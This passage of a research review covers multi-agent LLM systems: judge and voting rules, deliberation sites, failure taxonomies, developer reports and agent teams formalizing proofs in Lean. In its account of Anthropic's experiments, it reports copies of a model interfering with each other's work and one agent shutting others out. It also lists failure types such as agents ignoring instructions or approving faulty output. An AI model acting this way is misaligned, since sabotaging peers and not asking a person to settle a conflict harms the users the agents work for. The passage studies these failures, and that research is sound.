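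With so few cases, the gate's true success rate could plausibly lie between 68% and 90%. He and colleagues also chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same questions they report results on, and they warn that this may have inflated the gate's results. Using a single threshold for all six benchmarks reduced the gain to 1.1 points. The gate did best on school math, where all 11 of its reversals were right. On everyday knowledge, three of its five reversals were right.

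The study may also exaggerate the harm from wrong reversals, because it counts each one as the loss of a correct answer even though both sides can be wrong. If the majority had been right on all the other 511 splits, the overall figures would imply that split majorities were right about as often as unanimous panels (74.5% and 74.2% of the time). More likely, both sides were wrong on some of the splits, so GPT-4o's reversals may have lowered accuracy by less than the reported 1.4 points.

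Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, present AgentAuditor, a system that splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing. This produces a tree that branches where the agents' reasoning diverges. At each branch point, an auditor model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each side, then picks the better-supported branch. In an example about pizza, the auditor rejected one branch that mixed up quantities for different pizza sizes and another that added a person called Kate to the headcount.

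The researchers trained the auditor on cases with known answers so that it would not simply favor the more popular branch. Across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, it beat majority voting by an average of 3.2 points. On school math, it recovered the right answer in 65.4% of cases where only a minority had it, and kept 97.3% of correct majority answers. A model that judged the complete reasoning recovered 6.7% and kept 89.6%. On that test, AgentAuditor therefore gets more answers right than majority voting unless correct majorities are more than 24 times as common as correct minorities. Its lead over majority voting shrank to less than a point with Qwen2.5 7B, the strongest model tested, whose majority votes were already right more than 92% of the time.

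The auditor's instructions are to check whether each branch respects the problem's constraints, so this approach is promising for preserving a user's objective. An auditor could notice that one branch considered the stairs and the other did not. But Yang and colleagues measured only whether answers were correct.

Judging can work much better than it did for GPT-4o. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied different decision rules to the same 81,390 sets of eight answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the answers separately, and a judge using the same model ranked the reasoning behind them. Majority voting was right 63.8% of the time and the judge's first choice 69.0%. The best rules counted every answer but gave more weight to those the judge ranked higher, and were right 70.8% to 71.0% of the time.

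The judge's first choice beat the majority vote by 6 to 8 points on questions that DeepSeek usually got wrong or got right only some of the time. On questions it usually got right, the judge lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. The judge's advantage shrank as the number of answers grew, from 13.5 points with two answers to zero with 16.

These gains may be larger than in an ordinary system. To vary the model's reasoning, the researchers asked it to consider a different answer option each time, which probably scattered its answers and weakened the majority vote. Still, the study suggests why GPT-4o did so badly as a judge. It could replace the majority's answer and did so too often, whereas the best rules in this study used the vote count to constrain the judge.

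Discussion followed by a judge was less effective at recovering correct answers held by a minority of agents. In a separate test on 2,450 medical questions, Ji and colleagues had five agents answer, read one another's work and revise before a judge decided. When the most common initial answer was wrong but at least one agent was right, the system still reported that wrong answer 73% of the time. Overall, it scored 42.2%, compared with 41.1% for a simple vote that used less than half as many tokens.

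### Combining many people's views

When a request involves many people's opinions, there may be no minority with the correct answer. The aim is to find a statement that most of them can accept, and the voting rule seems to matter more for this than for multiple-choice tests. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) compared rules for choosing such a statement. Of the standard rules, the Borda count consistently did best. Majority voting did worse than picking a statement at random, probably because a statement can win the most first-place votes while being unacceptable to nearly everyone else.

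*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studies a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Each agent interviews its user, writes an opinion, and can propose a statement for the whole group. The agents then all rank the statements. The site picks the winner by the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements and uses the strength of each win to resolve cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

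The researchers compared this procedure with nine others on ten deliberations. To measure representation, a judge model read each agent's opinion and decided whether the agent would prefer the method's statement or one that a single model had written from all the opinions. To measure usefulness, the judge rated how ready the statement was to put into practice, from 1 for a general principle to 5 for a drafted policy. The table gives the scores from two judges, GPT-5.4 mini first and Claude Haiku 4.5 second.

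| Method | Preferred to the single model's statement | Readiness for use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements, Schulze method | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Same rankings, different formula (Bradley–Terry) | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| Single model, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Single model, told to take the strongest position | 42% / 71% | 1.7 / 1.1 |
| Single model, ordinary prompt | 50% / 50% (by definition) | 1.8 / 1.4 |
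| Five methods that choose from a prepared set of statements | 13–24% / 11–42% | 1.8–2.3 / 1.2–1.8 |

Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between representing opinions and reaching a usable statement. For example, few people would object to "the town should balance the needs of shoppers and drivers", but it doesn't settle what the town should do. The council could act on "Close the high street to cars on Saturdays from June", but some people will reject it.

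How much representation a specific statement loses depends heavily on which model is the judge. With GPT-5.4 mini as the judge, telling the single model to be specific lowered the preference rate to 26%, compared with 62% for the site's own method. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 87% and 93%. The trial covered only ten deliberations and had no ratings from the users themselves, so it is hard to tell which judge is more accurate. The researchers suggest having a model make the site's winning statement more specific, but they did not test this, and the rewrite would be another step at which the meaning could change.

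No decision rule can correct opinions that were already wrong before they were counted. Agents on the site often joined deliberations without asking their users about the topic, and the opinions they wrote in those cases were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 such opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Users could correct their agents' opinions, but only eight of the 91 users whose site-hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one.

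## Records of failures and successes in working systems

Researchers designed most of the tasks studied so far, often to provoke a particular failure. Logs, bug reports and developers' accounts from working systems can show what goes right or wrong when nobody is trying to provoke a failure. These records are weaker evidence about causes, because they rarely include a matched control and somebody chose which runs to publish.

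### Sorting failures into types

Cemri and colleagues introduced a classification that many later studies use in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), experts first developed it by analyzing traces, the step-by-step records of what agents did, and a language model then labeled a larger collection. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts that collection at 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems. The 14 types of failure fall into three groups, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes as follows:

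- **System design:** agents violate their task or role instructions, or have no rule for when to stop.
- **Inter-agent misalignment:** agents ignore one another's input, restart the conversation or stray from the task.
- **Task verification:** agents check results badly or not enough.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the groups' shares of the failures as 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, based on more than 200 traces. The shares add up to 100%, so they don't measure how often systems fail.

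Two of the 14 types come closest to losing a user's objective. *LumiMAS* (2025) explains that an agent disobeys the task specification when it fails to keep to the task's constraints or requirements, and that a task derails when agents deviate from the intended goal. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists rates for several types:

| Type of failure | Rate |
|---|---|
| Agent ignores explicit task instructions | 11.8% |
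| Agent approves faulty output | 9.1% |
| Agent goes ahead despite an ambiguity | 6.8% |
| Agent stops before the task is complete | 6.2% |
| Agent restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| Agent ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |

Inter-agent misalignment as a whole accounts for 32.3% in the same list. Subtracting the three types in the table that belong to this group leaves 21.4% for derailed tasks, withheld information and actions that do not match the agent's reasoning. Agents ignored their instructions about six times as often as they ignored one another, which fits the experiments in which agents readily adopted their peers' answers. But the paper reports these rates for its own runs, so they may differ from those in the 2025 collection.

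Labeling something a failure does not show that it spoiled the run. Repeating a step counts as a failure, yet in the same paper Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Labels can also differ between judges. *MAESTRO* (2026) used three more models to judge the final answers against the correct ones, and their explanations for the same failure sometimes differed. It also found that runs that go wrong often finish without an error message, so developers may have no reason to look at the log.

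The classification suits some systems better than others. Cemri and colleagues studied agents that share a workspace and a coordinating program, whereas *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents with private information. It adds a delegation failure called "scope distortion", whose closest match in the older classification is disobeying the task. In the outing example, though, the agent that buys castle tickets obeys its brief, which says "accessible venue preferred", so someone who read only that agent's log would find nothing wrong.

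### What developers report

Issue trackers, where developers and users report software problems, cover failures that somebody noticed. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, collected 22,848 closed issues from 21 popular projects and narrowed them to 944 about multi-agent systems. The most common problems were in how a system coordinates and runs its agents (orchestration and execution). The most frequent causes were faults in workflow, tool connections and memory.

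In one issue report, a manager agent passed on structured data where the software expected plain text, and the developer proposed a fixed message format. The failure was visible because the software checks the type of data it receives, but software does not normally check whether "must" has become "preferred". To report that kind of error, a user would have to notice it in the result and trace it to a handoff, so issue trackers probably undercount lost requirements.

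The researchers' selection may also have left out many relevant reports. In a trial on 500 issues, two people judged 102 relevant, a language model picked 110, and the two methods agreed on 452. This implies that the model found 82 of the 102 and added 28 that the people rejected. If a fifth of the full collection were relevant, as in that trial, it would contain about 4,700 relevant issues. Even the 11% rate found in a smaller sample would give about 2,500. The 944 are therefore a narrow selection, and the ranking of problems might differ in the rest.

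### A developer's experiments on its own models

Anthropic's August 2026 report on emerging multi-agent systems describes experiments the company ran on its own models rather than ordinary use. It is still informative because the models are recent and some groups of agents worked for hours with real software tools.

Agents often made the same choice without copying one another. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branches the same name. When agents could each build anything impressive, more than half built either a compiler that can compile itself or a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light. Agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures, even though they could communicate. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents will have different backgrounds and come from different developers. The surveys of separate models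 suggest that using different developers will add less variety than one might hope.

The agents also differed in how well they handled false reports. One agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four simulated scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped enough for the agent to notice contradictions, but nobody warned it that a scout might be unreliable. When the scout lied at higher rates, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

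Making agents more suspicious would not fix every failure. Anthropic also split facts among the agents in groups of four so that only the combined facts pointed to the right choice, as in HiddenBench. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Agents that trust everyone will believe the lying scout, but if they trust only the majority, they will ignore the colleague who holds the deciding fact. In the conformity experiments, prompts that encouraged independence had the same drawback.

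In a third experiment, three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. No result could satisfy all three instructions, so the best an agent could do for its user was to recognize the conflict and ask a person to settle it. The agents often assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they interfered with each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, though in some, one agent had first shut the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

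### Proving Fermat's Last Theorem

Some of the best evidence that many agents can hold to one objective comes from mathematics. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic reports that the work took 11 days and 13 million lines of code.

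Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that a group at Columbia University had designed for such projects. It works roughly like this:

1. A one-line statement of the theorem, written by people, sits at the top of a shared graph.
2. Any agent can split a statement into smaller ones that together imply it.
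3. Other agents usually check that a new statement is true as written before anyone works on it.
4. An agent writes a proof, and Lean checks it against the exact wording of the smaller statements it relies on.
5. Agents ask the graph which unproved statements are ready for work.

The graph protects the objective at every handoff because each agent receives the exact statement it has to prove instead of a summary. If someone weakened that statement to make it easier to prove, the proof that relied on the original would fail. By contrast, a brief that softens a requirement to "accessible venue preferred" causes no error.

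Lean can reject a bad proof, but it does not detect when the statement itself is false, so the agents relied on one another's reviews for that. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, describes a false lemma (a minor supporting theorem) that passed one review on the last day. Another agent then found a counterexample by computing a case that the first reviewer had only argued about. That evening, an agent rechecked a different lemma after a peer objected to it, found that its own argument had canceled a term on the wrong side, and decided to post a correction. This would count as a flip toward a peer's view in a debate experiment, but the agent could verify the objection itself, whereas many agents in the conformity experiments saw only their peers' answers.

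People occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing a particular theorem soon, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line goal. Because Prove2Me marks each statement as proved separately, they checked the result by recompiling all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then building them as a single project. A separate tool confirmed that the final theorem matched a reference statement fixed in advance, and a second, independently written checker accepted the whole proof. Before these checks, an agent told the team to describe the theorem only as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

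### Repeating the proof with a thousand agents

According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not solve the problems of multi-agent systems, because good organization also matters. A second proof of Fermat's theorem is a partial test of this conclusion. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents produced it in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. The agents used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long.

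One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine. They used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. A grader checked every proof they submitted to the common code. The lead received 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining.

The stronger model evidently needed less help with organization, but it also had an easier task. The agents started with fixed statements of the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. The run therefore shows that a large team can follow a precise plan with general-purpose tools, but not how much of the saving came from the better model, the larger team or the head start.

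### Following a proof that contains mistakes

A larger project to formalize the classification of finite simple groups used more human direction. Finite groups describe symmetry, and the classification lists the basic components from which all of them are built. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a complete Lean version with 43.1 million lines of code.

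In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have published the initial plan they gave the agents, which draws on 139 papers and books and contains 108 milestones. The Chinese outlet 虎嗅网 reports in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) that the work was further divided into about 380 smaller tasks. The project's page credits 31 people, so the system was far from autonomous.

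The published proof contained mistakes. Most were minor, but 34 needed more attention, and the most serious concerned a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The team could not reach the theorem by the published argument, so it kept the theorem and found another way to prove it. Similarly, if a museum is closed, a user planning an outing may want the agents to change the plan but keep the wheelchair requirement. However, expert group theorists advised on the classification, so the project does not show that agents could have made such repairs alone.

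An earlier and smaller project on the same classification, *FormaTheoria* (2026), also kept people involved. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the system paused for human input whenever something was doubtful. Agents worked in parallel on independent tasks but took turns making changes that could affect the whole project. This was 4.2 times as fast as doing everything in sequence.

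### What a proof checker cannot confirm

Lean can check that a proof matches its formal statement, but people must confirm that the statement says what they meant. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. The final statement uses standard definitions from Mathlib, the main community library for Lean, so a mistaken definition elsewhere in the 13 million lines could not have changed its meaning.

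Checking that the formal statement matches the intended theorem is harder for the classification of finite simple groups, which refers to 26 exceptional groups and many infinite families. If the code defined one family too broadly, Lean might accept a valid proof of a much weaker theorem. *FormaTheoria* contains both easier and harder statements to check. One of its theorems mentions only finite groups, whether their size is odd, and a standard property called solvability. Another names three families of matrix groups, two of which the project had to construct itself. It proves that groups with a certain property belong to the three families, and that every group in those families has the property. The second part would be false if a family included groups without the property, so proving it rules out some definitions that are too broad.

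Links to the original text can also help people check definitions. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a later project on a 7,500-page geometry reference, uses permanent tags to connect each piece of code to the passage it represents.

Even a correct statement covers only part of what a user might want. When asked to assess the first Fermat proof, Claude wrote that it was unreadable as mathematics and would not meet most of Mathlib's entry rules. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement from another file word for word. One update of Lean and Mathlib changed 26% of the proof files. These problems would matter to a user who wanted a library that others could build on, though not to one who asked only for a checked proof.

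Large groups did much worse without a checkable statement. For its August report, Anthropic had groups of agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Newer models merged most of their code, but every version of the game was bad, with confusing controls and a pace that people could not follow. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference. Measuring only how much code the agents merged would not have revealed that nobody would want to play the game.

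### Missing comparisons

Neither Fermat project included a single agent with the same model, starting material and budget, so we can't tell from them how much the team contributed. The closest comparison in Anthropic's August report is a search for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. A group of 45 communicating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many per token, but the separate agents had to look in the main directories, and roughly half of the group's finds were outside them. Within those directories, Anthropic considered the two methods comparable. The methods found only 12 flaws in common, so a user who wanted to find as many as possible would have benefited from using both.

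Developers also have more reason to publish a proof of a famous theorem than a failed project. Anthropic discloses that its early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed but describes them in only a few sentences. Claude chose most of the excerpts in the published timeline, and the team removed the agents' notes from the proof before releasing it. Other researchers can check every line of the mathematics but cannot count how often the agents misunderstood one another while writing it.
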